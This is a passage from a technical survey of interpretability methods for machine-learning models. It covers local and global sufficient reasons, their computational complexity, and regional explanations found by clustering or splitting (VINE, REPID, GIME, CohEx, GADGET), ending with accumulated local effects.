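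*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) uses boxes, which give a range for each feature within which the prediction stays the same. A box supports "even if" statements. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that she would still be refused even if her income were between 20,000 and 35,000 and her age between 30 and 50. Despite the name, a regional descriptor is a local explanation.

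Anchors, polytopes and boxes all mark out a region where a prediction stays the same or similar, but the reasons for the prediction may hold over a different region. In the three-feature example, the slope of +3 for *X*₁ holds wherever *X*₃ is positive, which is half of all inputs, including many with a negative output. The anchor for a positive output covers only 25% to 30% of inputs and does not include the slope.

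### Judging a model from a handful of explanations

Someone who wants to judge a whole model from local explanations has to decide which ones to read. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed together with LIME, picks a small set *V* of instances for this purpose. It first computes an overall importance *Iⱼ* for each feature from the weights in all the local explanations. It then looks for the set with the largest total

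$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf 1\big[\text{some explanation in }V\text{ uses feature }j\big]\;I_j .$$

A greedy search repeatedly adds the instance that raises this total most, until it reaches the number of explanations the reader is willing to inspect. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, non-experts who saw a few LIME explanations could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better.

But *c*(*V*) counts the features that appear in the explanations, regardless of how the model uses them. In the three-feature example, one accurate explanation from the half with positive *X*₃ includes both *X*₁ and *X*₃. Adding an instance from the other half, where *X*₁ has the opposite effect, cannot increase *c*(*V*), so SP-LIME does not favour doing so. Choosing instances at random avoids this problem but easily misses rare behaviour. If a model is wrong on 1% of its inputs, the probability that ten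 random instances include none of these cases is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

### Sufficient reasons

Researchers in formal explainability look for explanations that come with a proof instead of an estimate. Their central concept is the sufficient reason, a set of features *S* whose values settle the prediction whatever the other features are. It can apply to one input or to all of them:

$$\text{local: } f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\ \text{ for all } z,\qquad \text{global: } f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } z.$$

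Here (*x*_S; *z*_S̄) is an input that takes the features in *S* from *x* and the rest from *z*. For example, a model might approve a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or if income is high and debt is low. It also receives the applicant's postcode but ignores it. For an applicant with a guarantor, the guarantor alone is a sufficient reason. For an applicant approved without one, income and debt together are a sufficient reason. If an applicant has low income, high debt and no guarantor, the refusal has two shortest reasons, which combine the lack of a guarantor with either low income or high debt. The only minimal global reason consists of guarantor, income and debt.

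Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a classifier with yes-or-no features has exactly one minimal global reason. This set of features contains every feature that is indispensable for at least one input. If the postcode is not in the set, an auditor knows that the model never uses it. But a feature that affects only one rare kind of applicant also belongs in the set, so the set may include nearly every feature.

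The shortest local reason for a prediction is never longer than the shortest global one, but a prediction can have very many equally short local reasons. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 different shortest reasons, one for each set of 10 conditions.

For tabular data, a sufficient reason always exists, because fixing all the features settles the prediction. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that one may not exist for inputs of varying size, such as texts and molecules. The text "great" is positive, but it is also part of the negative text "not great", so neither it nor any part of it can guarantee a positive label. They prove that sufficient reasons exist for every input only if no input is contained in another with a different label. Nine of the ten molecular,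 protein and text datasets they checked break this condition. In a dataset of film reviews, 21% of the entries are contained in an entry with the opposite label, partly because it includes sentence fragments as separate entries.

### The difficulty of finding the shortest reason

Bassan, Amir and Katz found that it depends on the model whether a reason for all inputs is harder to find than a reason for one. Their results below assume yes-or-no features and two possible outputs.

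| Model | Shortest local reason | Shortest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

In a polynomial-time algorithm, the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Computer scientists know of no such algorithm for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and they believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

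In a linear classifier, a local reason is easier to find than a global one. Each feature's contribution to one prediction is its weight times its value, so the largest contributions give the shortest local reason, while a global reason has to account for all combinations of values. In decision trees and neural networks, the global reason is easier to find because the minimal one is unique. An algorithm can drop unnecessary features one at a time, in any order, and always arrive at the same set. For a local reason, the order affects the result, and the algorithm may have to compare exponentially many sets. These results concern the worst case, so a particular tree may still be easy to explain.

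### Reasons that hold most of the time

A strict guarantee must hold for every combination of values, including absurd ones, so the reasons become long. Probabilistic versions require only that the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ. Anchors are a heuristic form of the local version. For the global version, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) averages the local probability over all inputs.

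Adding a feature to a local reason can make it worse. Suppose a model approves applicants who have a high income or a guarantor, and half of all applicants have each, independently. An applicant with a low income and a guarantor is approved. With no features fixed, a random applicant gets the same decision with a probability of 75%, but fixing the low income reduces this to 50%. Averaged over all applicants, however, fixing income raises the probability of the same decision from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls as more features are fixed, which allows an algorithm to search for a global reason by removing one feature at a time.

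In the main results below, a reason is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a reason, and smallest if no other reason has fewer features. "Intractable" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

| Task | Model and assumptions | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a minimal reason | Decision tree; independent features | Polynomial time | Intractable |
| Find a minimal reason | Neural network or tree ensemble; probabilities from a fixed dataset | Polynomial time | Intractable |
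| Approximate the smallest reason | Neural network or tree ensemble; fixed dataset and independent features | Greedy search comes within a bounded factor | No bounded factor is possible, even with a single record, unless P = NP |

When there are many features, a fixed dataset covers only a tiny part of the input space, so a reason that works on the dataset may miss interactions elsewhere. Koriche and Bounia (November 2026) remove the restriction to a fixed dataset in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*. Their theorem applies to any black-box classifier with two outputs, if the features are discrete and independent and each of their values has a non-zero probability. With high probability, their algorithm finds a set of at most *k* features that is within ε of the best such set. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features but exponential in *k*. The corresponding local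 problem is NP-hard even for decision trees.

The method relies on a formula for the relevance of a set *K*, meaning the probability that two inputs with the same values for *K* get the same output. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and *f*_K is the average output given the values of *K*, then

$$\text{relevance}(K)=\tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb E[f_K^2]\big).$$

The algorithm estimates these averages by querying the model. In artificial tests with hidden interactions, it found the right features where greedy search usually failed. On nine real datasets with neural networks, it reached the exact optimum in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for greedy search. But greedy search was never more than 0.018 from the optimum and took a fraction of a second, while the algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the five datasets reported in detail. The theorem's guarantee was also weak in these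 tests, because Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35 and no set can have an error above 0.5.

Short global reasons can leave many predictions undetermined. For a network that judges the outcome of noughts and crosses, the best three squares have an error of 0.326, so two boards that match on those squares get different outputs about a third of the time. With five of the nine squares, the error is still 0.249. For COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best three tests are "older than 31", "more than two prior offences" and "in the age group under 25", with an error of 0.138. The assumption of independent features is wrong here, because two of the eight groups these tests define would contain people who are both over 31 and under 25.

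The hardness of the local problem does not rule out every guarantee. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran explain one prediction with a linear formula that has at most *k* non-zero weights and matches the black box exactly at the instance. They work with yes-or-no features and create copies of the instance by flipping features at random, with a parameter σ that controls how close the copies stay. The relevance error measures how much the model's output varies among copies that the formula cannot tell apart from the instance. Finding the formula with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks, but they prove that

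$$\text{relevance error}\;\le\;(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\times\text{fidelity error},$$

where the fidelity error is the ordinary squared error of the formula on the copies, scaled to the range of the outputs. For five features, the factor is 32 if all inputs are equally likely. It falls to 1.9 at σ = 2, where each feature flips with a probability of 12%. The guarantee is therefore weak for distant inputs, but the user can state how local the explanation is meant to be. In experiments, these formulas had a lower relevance error than LIME's, which did not even match the black box's output at the instance itself.

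### A person refused a loan

The best argument for local explanations is that many people want to understand only one case. Someone who was refused a loan does not need to know how the model treats other applicants, and a summary of how it treats them may be wrong for her, just as the average for cool days was wrong for the 8 °C day in the bike-rental forest.

Local explanations can also be more specific. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran give the example of a borrower with an 8% interest rate, where a short credit history adds 11 percentage points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) recommends counterfactual explanations for people who want to know what they can do about an unfavourable decision. These explanations identify the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

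However, an applicant who acts on such advice changes her input to the model, so even she needs to know which inputs the explanation covers. The credit-risk example shows how a wrong boundary can mislead her. She may also be unable to tell whether the lender chose the most useful reason. If thousands of equally short reasons are correct, the lender can give the one that is least embarrassing or hardest to act on without saying anything false. A reason with a stated boundary at least gives her something to check. If the lender claims that "income below 30,000 and no guarantor" is sufficient for a refusal, a single approved applicant who fits that description disproves the claim.

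## How can regions be found by grouping instances the model treats alike?

A single local explanation has no stated boundary on where it applies, but many of them together can suggest one. If a model responds in much the same way to many instances, their local explanations will be similar, and whatever the instances have in common may define a region. Methods based on this idea first group instances by their explanations, each of which is a curve or a list of scores. They then look for a description of each group in terms of features, so that a reader can check whether a new case belongs to it.

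### How VINE works

Britton's VINE method handles one feature at a time. For the hour of day in the bike-rental data, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the ICE curve of every record and cluster the curves by slope. Britton first tried comparing the heights of the curves, but this produced groups that a person would recognise as wrong.
2. For each cluster, fit a decision tree with a single split that separates its members from all other records. The split, such as "working day = no", becomes the cluster's description.
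3. Merge clusters whose descriptions use the same feature in the same direction with nearly the same threshold, within 5% of a feature's range. Without this step, several clusters often end up with almost the same description.
4. Draw the average curve of each remaining cluster in colour, together with the PD curve in black.

The reader relies on the PD curve unless a record fits one of the region descriptions, so the regions act as exceptions to the global explanation. For the hour of day, one exception is non-working days. For temperature, the PD curve shows ridership jumping at around 75 °F. VINE also finds that the jump is larger in the late afternoon and evening, that ridership in the morning and early afternoon stays mostly flat until it is very hot, and that ridership on warm winter days has a high peak at a lower temperature. Britton points out that a company with only the PD curve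 might reduce its fleet in winter and miss these profitable warm days.

### Does VINE find real interactions?

Britton tested VINE on one model for each of three datasets. In the first test, the one-split descriptions were far more accurate for VINE's clusters than for random groups of records. This shows that the clusters are not pure noise, but random groups are an easy baseline to beat.

The second test used the H-statistic to rank the features that interact with the plotted feature. If VINE works, its descriptions should mostly use features near the top of that ranking.

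| Data | Records | Features | Describing feature in the top three | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of diabetes | 442 | 10 | 60.5% | 30.0% |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 13 | 64.2% | 23.1% |
| Hourly bike rentals | 17,379 | 11 | 65.7% | 27.3% |

VINE's descriptions used strongly interacting features at least twice as often as expected by chance. However, correlated features can distort the H-statistic and ICE curves in the same way. The figures also come from a single run, and Britton notes that they vary between runs.

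### The Information Ceiling

Britton's third test, the Information Ceiling, measures how well someone could predict the model's output from the plots alone. A program reads the height of the relevant curve for each feature and adds these values to the average prediction. The score is the *R*² between these totals and the model's actual outputs. For VINE, the program uses the curve whose description fits the record. If several fit, it takes their average, and if none fits, it uses the PD curve.

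VINE scored higher than PD curves on all three datasets and higher than ICE curves on two. The second result is surprising because each ICE curve describes a single record, while VINE averages these curves. Britton suggests that unrealistic inputs make ICE curves unstable and that averaging reduces this instability.

A simpler reason may be that an ICE curve gives exactly the model's prediction at the record's own feature value, so a reader needs only one curve and no addition. Adding up the curves for all features counts each interaction more than once. If each curve is centred on its own mean, this overcounting can be calculated for the three-feature example, where the slope for *X*₁ is +3 or −3 depending on the sign of *X*₃.

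| Curves | How the sum treats the interaction | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Leaves it out | 10% |
| ICE | Counts it twice | 10% |
| VINE, two clusters each for *X*₁ and *X*₃ | Counts part of it twice | 33% |
| VINE, two clusters for *X*₁ only | Counts it once | 100% |

VINE can therefore beat ICE curves even without noise or unrealistic inputs. The test compares VINE fairly with PD curves for readers who add up effects, as Britton expects people to do. But a low score for ICE curves does not mean they contain less information about the model.

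### Impossible months

Britton used an early version of VINE to debug a bike-rental model that had both season and month as features. For spring records, predicted ridership was well below the PD curve when the month was set to July or later. Spring cannot fall in December, so Britton suggests adding a validation rule for incoming data or, more likely, dropping one of the two features.

The strange combinations came from the ICE procedure, which changes the month but not the season. VINE had thus found two redundant features and a part of the input space where the model's output means little, rather than a group of real days for which the model makes bad predictions.

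VINE works only on tabular data and is best suited to numerical features. It compares every pair of ICE curves, so computation grows with the square of the number of records. The bike data have 151 million pairs for each feature, and Britton warns that datasets with more than 50,000 rows take at least several minutes. Britton did not test VINE with users, so the debugging example shows only what VINE's developer could find.

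### Good clusters with bad descriptions

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, argue that VINE's separate steps can produce misleading groups. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and because VINE fits a separate tree for each cluster, the descriptions may overlap. Their example has six features, of which three matter. If *u* is the feature of interest and *s* and *t* are the other two, the function without noise is

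$$f=0.2s-8u+8u\,\mathbf 1[s>0]+16u\,\mathbf 1[t=0].$$

The slope for *u* therefore takes four values:

| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* > 0 | 16 | 0 |
| *s* ≤ 0 | 8 | −8 |

Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 samples and applied VINE to it. With two clusters, VINE sensibly divided the curves by *t*, which has the stronger interaction with *u*. With five, the merging step left three clusters, two of which still mixed curves with clearly different slopes.

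The table suggests how this can happen even if the clustering is perfect. The correct description of the curves with slope 16 is "*s* > 0 and *t* = 0", but a tree with one split can include only one of these conditions. If it uses "*t* = 0", half of the records that fit the description have a slope of 8. If the cluster with slope 8 is also described by "*t* = 0", VINE merges the two clusters, and the combined curve has a slope of about 12, which is wrong for both.

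A defender of clustering can reply that the problem is with the description, not the clusters. A tree with two splits would describe all four groups exactly, and a tool could report how many of the records that fit a description belong to the cluster. VINE already displays an accuracy figure for each description. Having to choose the number of clusters is not a decisive objection either, because methods that split the data directly also need a rule for when to stop.

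Clustering can have an advantage over algorithms that judge one split at a time. Suppose the slope for *u* is +1 when *s* and *t* have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. No single split on *s* or *t* makes the curves more alike, so such an algorithm may never make a first split. Clustering by slope finds the two groups, although they need a longer description than VINE allows.

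Herbinger and colleagues' example is only one simulated function, but the problem with one-split descriptions arises whenever a feature's effect depends on two others, as the effect of the hour does in the bike data. Their own method builds regions by splitting on the features, so the splits describe every region. In the example, it recovered the four groups and removed 97.5% of the heterogeneity.

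### Clustering by attributions

VINE produces a separate set of regions for every feature. An analyst can get one set for the whole model by clustering instances by their SHAP values, with one value per feature. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calls this supervised clustering and gives two reasons for preferring it to clustering by feature values. Clustering by feature values requires some way to compare a kilogram of weight with a year of age, and it gives irrelevant features as much influence as relevant ones. SHAP values all share the unit of the model's output and are close to zero for features that hardly affect the prediction. For a model of mortality risk, the method grouped people who had similar risks for similar reasons.

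Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, tested whether clusters of SHAP values recover known subgroups. They simulated 1,500 records with ten features and three classes. A record usually belonged to the third class if its first feature was positive and its second negative, or the reverse. A map of the raw data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values separated these two subgroups for a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network.

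On real data, the clusters depended heavily on the type of model. For handwritten digits, the most accurate model was a neural network that recognises strokes anywhere in the image, but its clusters were among the least distinct. SHAP scores each pixel, and the same stroke falls on different pixels in different images. For data on Alzheimer's disease, boosted trees produced several subgroups within each diagnosis, while a neural network showed a gradual progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. This comparison is less clear because the network, unlike the boosted trees, could be trained only on the 737 patients without missing values.

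Lin and Fukuyama also warn that UMAP, a popular method for drawing such data in two dimensions, can show clusters that do not exist. They suggest that patients in different clusters might benefit from different treatments, but the clusters reflect only how a model arrives at a diagnosis and provide no evidence about treatment.

### The same scores for opposite effects

Like similar predictions, similar attributions do not guarantee that two instances respond to a feature in the same way. In the three-feature example, SHAP divides the interaction equally between *X*₁ and *X*₃, which gives the following values:

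| Instance | Output | SHAP value of *X*₁ | SHAP value of *X*₃ | Slope for *X*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ = 0.5, *X*₃ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | +3 |
| *X*₁ = −0.6, *X*₃ = −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −3 |
| *X*₁ = −0.5, *X*₃ = 0.1 | −1.4 | −0.75 | −0.65 | +3 |

Clustering by SHAP values would group the first two instances together, although raising *X*₁ has opposite effects on their predictions. Clustering ICE curves for *X*₁ by slope would group the first with the third. Attributions are suited to finding instances where the same features contributed similar amounts to the prediction, but less suited to finding a region where changing a feature has a predictable effect.

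The example also shows why a cluster of explanations may have no short description. *X*₁ has a positive SHAP value if *X*₁ and *X*₃ have the same sign. These instances lie in two opposite corners of the feature space, and no single condition on *X*₁ or *X*₃ can separate them from the rest.

### SUBPLEX

*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) leaves part of the grouping to the user. It first compresses the attribution vectors with principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with a few that preserve most of the variation. It then groups the vectors with *k*-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of *k* centres, and draws all instances on a map. The user can select points on the map, inspect their average attributions and make the selected points a new group.

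To test the compression step, Chan and colleagues created 10,000 records whose class depended on one feature in the first half and another in the second. They computed LIME attributions and added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of noise. Without compression, *k*-means became slow and much less accurate, but with compression it reliably recovered the two halves. The test favoured the method because the data had only two clearly different groups and *k*-means was given the correct number of groups.

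Chan and colleagues also describe how an expert in credit scoring used SUBPLEX on a neural network trained on 6,600 loan applications. The expert added random features, retrained the network and looked for groups whose scores these features influenced. The random features had little influence on the scores of applicants with a few strong attributions, but more on those of applicants without a clear reason for their score. The expert concluded that the network was less reliable for unusual applicants and considered generating more training data for such cases.

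This is a more convincing use for debugging than the impossible months, because it concerns how the model treats real applicants. But SUBPLEX describes a group by its average attributions and gives no rule for membership. The expert learned that some applicants are at risk, but would need a further step to state who they are. The map also exaggerates the gaps between groups, because it pulls members of the same group closer together to make the groups easier to see. A user who draws new groups on the map should check them against the original attributions.

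### Which explanation applies to a new instance?

Without a description of the groups, a reader cannot tell which explanation to use for a new case. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, show that the explanations themselves are often easy to reduce. They start with several hundred local models *gᵢ* and look for a small set *S* that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{i\in S}\ell\big(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\big).$$

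Each instance may use whichever model in *S* fits it best. A greedy search that adds one model at a time always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in error. In many of the tests, five models predicted the black box's output on new data about as well as 500 did.

Finding the minimum in the formula, and so the best model for an instance, requires knowing the black box's output for that instance. For new instances, Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore use the model assigned to the nearest training record. This worked reasonably well in general, but on census data about income, a single linear model imitated the black box better than even the full set of local models. They also note that the instances assigned to one model need not form a continuous region.

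GIME, presented by Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, learns the explanations and their regions together. The user chooses the number of groups *K*. Each group has a linear model with weights *θₖ* and a direction *φₖ* in feature space, and an instance *x* belongs to group *k* with probability

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\tau\,\varphi_k^{\top}x/\lVert x\rVert\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\!\big(\tau\,\varphi_l^{\top}x/\lVert x\rVert\big)} .$$

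The constant τ sets how sharp the borders are. GIME starts from a *k*-means clustering of the features. It then alternates between adjusting the directions with the linear models fixed and refitting the linear models with the directions fixed. Both steps reduce the error in imitating the black box, weighted by these probabilities.

Gao and colleagues compared GIME with two simpler procedures. One clusters the features and then fits an explanation to each group, and the other computes local explanations, clusters them and averages those in each cluster. The numbers below are errors in predicting the black box's output around new instances, so lower is better.

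| Data | Cluster features, then explain | Explain, then cluster | GIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of cars | 0.157 | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| Wine quality | 0.283 | 0.346 | 0.236 |
| Crime in communities | 0.288 | 0.515 | 0.240 |
| Film reviews | 0.349 | 0.307 | 0.271 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| Newsgroup articles | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.318 |

On all three tabular datasets, clustering instances by their explanations did worse than clustering them by their features, which ignores the model. This may be partly because the procedure averages explanations instead of refitting them. It also has to assign each new instance to a group by its features, even though it formed the groups without regard to whether features could distinguish them. GIME avoids this problem and had the lowest error on every dataset.

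For the car data, GIME found four groups: American cars with many cylinders, American cars with few, Japanese cars with small engines and European cars with low acceleration. These labels summarise the largest entries of *φₖ* and are not exact rules. The formula allows only flat borders through the origin, because two groups meet where *φₖ*ᵀ*x* = *φₗ*ᵀ*x*. In the three-feature example, GIME could place a border at *X*₃ = 0, but not at *X*₃ = 0.5 unless someone first shifted the data or added a constant feature.

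Gao and colleagues also asked five people to match new instances to explanations and predict the model's output. For the car data, the participants matched 96% of instances correctly with GIME and 84% with the next best method, and predicted 92% correctly, compared with 80%. Each person judged five instances per method, so each difference is three answers out of 25.

### CohEx

Meng and colleagues begin by listing properties that cohort explanations should have. The local explanations within a cohort should be close to the cohort's own explanation, and there should be few cohorts. The cohorts should occupy separate parts of the feature space, since otherwise it is hard to say what each one represents. VINE fails this condition because distant instances can have similar explanations.

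Another property is locality, which means that a cohort's explanation should depend only on how the model behaves inside the cohort. Meng and colleagues measure this by replacing some of the model's outputs outside the cohort with random ones and recording how much the explanation changes. The last property is stability, which means that repeated runs should produce the same cohorts and that adding one random instance to a cohort should not greatly change its explanation.

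Averaging ordinary SHAP values violates locality, because SHAP fills in absent features with values from the whole dataset. In the three-feature example, an instance with positive *X*₃ has a SHAP value of 1.5*X*₁ for the first feature. If those values come only from records with positive *X*₃, the SHAP value is 3*X*₁, which is the feature's actual contribution in that region. This makes the method circular, because the explanations depend on cohorts that should themselves depend on the explanations.

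CohEx deals with this by alternating between the two. It picks random records as centres and assigns every record to the nearest centre, which guarantees that the cohorts are separate. It recomputes each local explanation using only the records in the same cohort, and then adds or removes centres to reduce

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\lVert w_x-e_j\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt{\max\!\Big(\frac{k-k^*}{|X|},0\Big)} .$$

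Here *wₓ* is the local explanation of *x*, *eⱼ* is the average explanation in cohort *Xⱼ*, and the second term penalises having more than the expected number of cohorts, *k*\*. The algorithm repeats these steps until the result stops improving, then restarts from new random centres and keeps the best result.

Meng and colleagues compared four methods on a model of hourly bike rentals, using four cohorts for each method. They adapted VINE and REPID (Herbinger and colleagues' splitting method) to use SHAP values instead of ICE curves. "One-pass clustering" is CohEx without the recomputation.

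| Method | Error within cohorts | Change caused by the model's behaviour elsewhere | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE (adapted) | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID (adapted) | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| One-pass clustering | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

CohEx clearly improved locality. In a simulated medical example, it was the only method to find a group of patients for whom family history mattered more than age. Its lower error within cohorts is harder to interpret, because each method was scored on its own SHAP values. A record's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction for the comparison data, and this difference tends to be smaller within a cohort of similar records. In a cohort of one record, every SHAP value is zero, so the error is zero even though the explanation gives no information. On handwritten digits,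 CohEx's error of 1.31 was hardly better than REPID's 1.35, given a spread of 0.30 between runs.

CohEx's regions are separate but lack short descriptions. A rule such as "closer to this record than to the three others" is exact, but few readers could apply it to 11 features. Meng and colleagues therefore list the features in which each cohort is most uniform or most unusual, and suggest that future versions restrict the regions to simple rules.

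The cohorts also change from run to run. The last column of the table reports agreement between runs as the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0% for chance agreement. CohEx scores 44%, so two analysts who ran it on the same model and data could report quite different regions, each still with a coherent explanation. Meng and colleagues attribute this variation to the random search and leave it as an open problem.

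## How can regions be found by splitting the feature space?

Splitting the feature space considers only groups that already have a description, such as "working day = yes", and selects those in which the model behaves most uniformly. Clustering, by contrast, forms groups first and describes them afterwards, so the descriptions may fit badly. A decision tree can split the feature space by recursive partitioning. It splits the data at a threshold on one feature and then splits each part again, so a short list of conditions defines each region. The regions do not overlap, and together they cover the whole input space.

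Herbinger and colleagues designed REPID (2022) to do this for the PD curve of one feature. Their later method, GADGET, finds a single set of regions for several features at once and also works with other kinds of curves.

### What the search minimises

An ordinary regression tree looks for regions with similar outcomes. REPID looks for regions where the ICE curves have similar shapes. It first centres each curve by subtracting the curve's own average over a grid of values *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ:

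$$h^{(i)}_j(v)=\mathrm{ICE}^{(i)}_j(v)-\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathrm{ICE}^{(i)}_j(v_k).$$

The heterogeneity of feature *j* in a region *A* is the total squared distance between these curves and their regional average:

$$R_j(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i\in A}\Big(h^{(i)}_j(v_k)-\bar h_{j,A}(v_k)\Big)^2 .$$

The algorithm tries every permitted split feature and every threshold, adds up the heterogeneity of the two resulting parts, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats this search within each part. The search is greedy because it takes the best split at each step without looking ahead.

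In GADGET, the user chooses a set *S* of features to explain and a set *Z* of features on which the algorithm may split. The two sets can overlap. The algorithm sums *Rⱼ* over the features in *S*, so all of these features share one set of regions. REPID is the special case with one feature in *S* and all the others in *Z*.

Centring matters because an ICE curve's height depends on features that have nothing to do with feature *j*. Suppose the three-feature example had an extra term 30*X*₂. The ICE curves for *X*₁ would then differ enormously in height, and without centring the search would split on *X*₂ first, although *X*₂ interacts with nothing. Herbinger and colleagues state the general requirement as the local decomposability axiom. In the notation of the functional decomposition, a local effect must have the form

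$$h^{(i)}_j(v)=f_j(v)+\sum_{\varnothing\neq W\subseteq -j} f_{W\cup j}\big(v,x^{(i)}_W\big),$$

where −*j* is the set of all features other than *j*. Every term on the right involves feature *j*. The main effect *fⱼ* is the same for all records, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the regional average, and only interactions with feature *j* contribute to the heterogeneity.

They also prove that enough splits can reduce the heterogeneity of every feature in *S* to zero in every region, provided that *Z* contains all the features that interact with those in *S*. Inside such a region, the joint effect of the features in *S* is the sum of their separate curves. But the theorem does not limit the number of regions, and a region with a single record has no heterogeneity for any model. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on how much heterogeneity a few splits can remove.

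### The search on a small example

One split is enough for the three-feature function, whose global curves have a fidelity of only 10%. With *X*₁ as the feature of interest, the centred ICE curves are 3*v* for records with positive *X*₃ and −3*v* for the others. The table shows heterogeneity averaged over records and grid points.

| Split | Below the threshold | Above the threshold | Weighted average |
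|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3 |
| *X*₂, at any threshold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *X*₃ at 0.5 | 2.67 | 0 | 2 |
| *X*₃ at 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.55 |
| *X*₃ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The part above 0.5 contains only rising curves, so its heterogeneity is zero. The part below contains three quarters of the records, and a third of their curves rise while the rest fall. In general, a split at *X*₃ = *t* leaves an average heterogeneity of 6|*t*| / (1 + |*t*|), which falls steadily towards zero as *t* approaches the true border.

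GADGET placed the split at −0.003 for the neural network trained on noisy samples of this function. The regional curves were almost straight, and Herbinger and colleagues used their slopes to approximate the network as −2.9*X*₁ + 1.05*X*₃ below the split and 2.93*X*₁ + 1.07*X*₃ above it, plus a constant. The true coefficients are ±3 for *X*₁ and 1 for *X*₃.

The same interaction is harder to remove when *X*₃ is the feature of interest. The effect of *X*₃ jumps by 6*X*₁ at zero, so the size of the jump varies gradually with *X*₁, and the regions have to come from splitting on *X*₁. Dividing the range of *X*₁ into *k* equal strips leaves a heterogeneity of 3/*k*², which is 0.75 for two strips and 0.19 for four and never reaches zero. Whether a few regions are enough therefore depends on the strength of the interaction and on how abrupt or gradual it is.

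### When to stop splitting

GADGET stops splitting at a maximum tree depth or a minimum number of records in a region. It also requires each new split to bring at least a fraction γ of the previous split's improvement. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a depth between 3 and 6 and a γ between 0.1 and 0.25.

In the last example, the first split on *X*₁ removes 75% of the original heterogeneity, and splitting one of the halves again removes another 9%. With γ = 0.2, the second split would have to remove at least 15%, so the search stops at two regions. With γ = 0.1, it would have to remove only 7.5%, so the search continues. Two analysts who follow the recommendations can therefore report different numbers of regions for the same model.

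A threshold on improvement does not prevent splits on noise, because the algorithm measures improvement on the same records it used to choose the split. Herbinger and colleagues therefore suggest first filtering the features with PINT, their test of how much heterogeneity appears by chance when a model learns from shuffled outcomes. In one simulation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ interacted, *X*₃ was almost a copy of *X*₂, and *X*₄ was irrelevant. Without the filter, GADGET also split on *X*₃ and sometimes on *X*₄. With the filter, it split only on *X*₁ and *X*₂ and removed about as much heterogeneity.

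This test compares the regions with the formula that generated the data, but the regions are meant to describe the model. If a model has learned to use *X*₃ in place of *X*₂, a split on *X*₃ describes it correctly. PINT has a similar problem. Herbinger and colleagues construct a case where *X*₃ closely follows the exponential of *X*₂, and the outcome depends on the product of *X*₁ and that exponential. A model can easily learn the simpler product of *X*₁ and *X*₃, and PINT may then flag *X*₃ more often than its error rate allows. These extra flags are false alarms about the data, but they may describe the model correctly.

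### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid most of the unrealistic inputs that distort PD curves when features are correlated. To draw an ALE curve for temperature, divide the temperature range into short intervals. For the interval from 10 to 12 °C, take only the records whose temperature lies in it, predict each one at 10 °C and at 12 °C, and average the differences. The curve is the running total of these averages:

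$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v)=\sum_{k\le k(v)}\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i\in \text{interval }k}\Big[f\big(z_k,x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)-f\big(z_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)\Big].$$

Here *z*ₖ₋₁ and *z*ₖ are the ends of interval *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of records in it, and *k*(*v*) is the interval that contains *v*. Each record's feature value is changed only to the ends of its own interval, so the model never predicts rentals for a snowy day at 30 °C.

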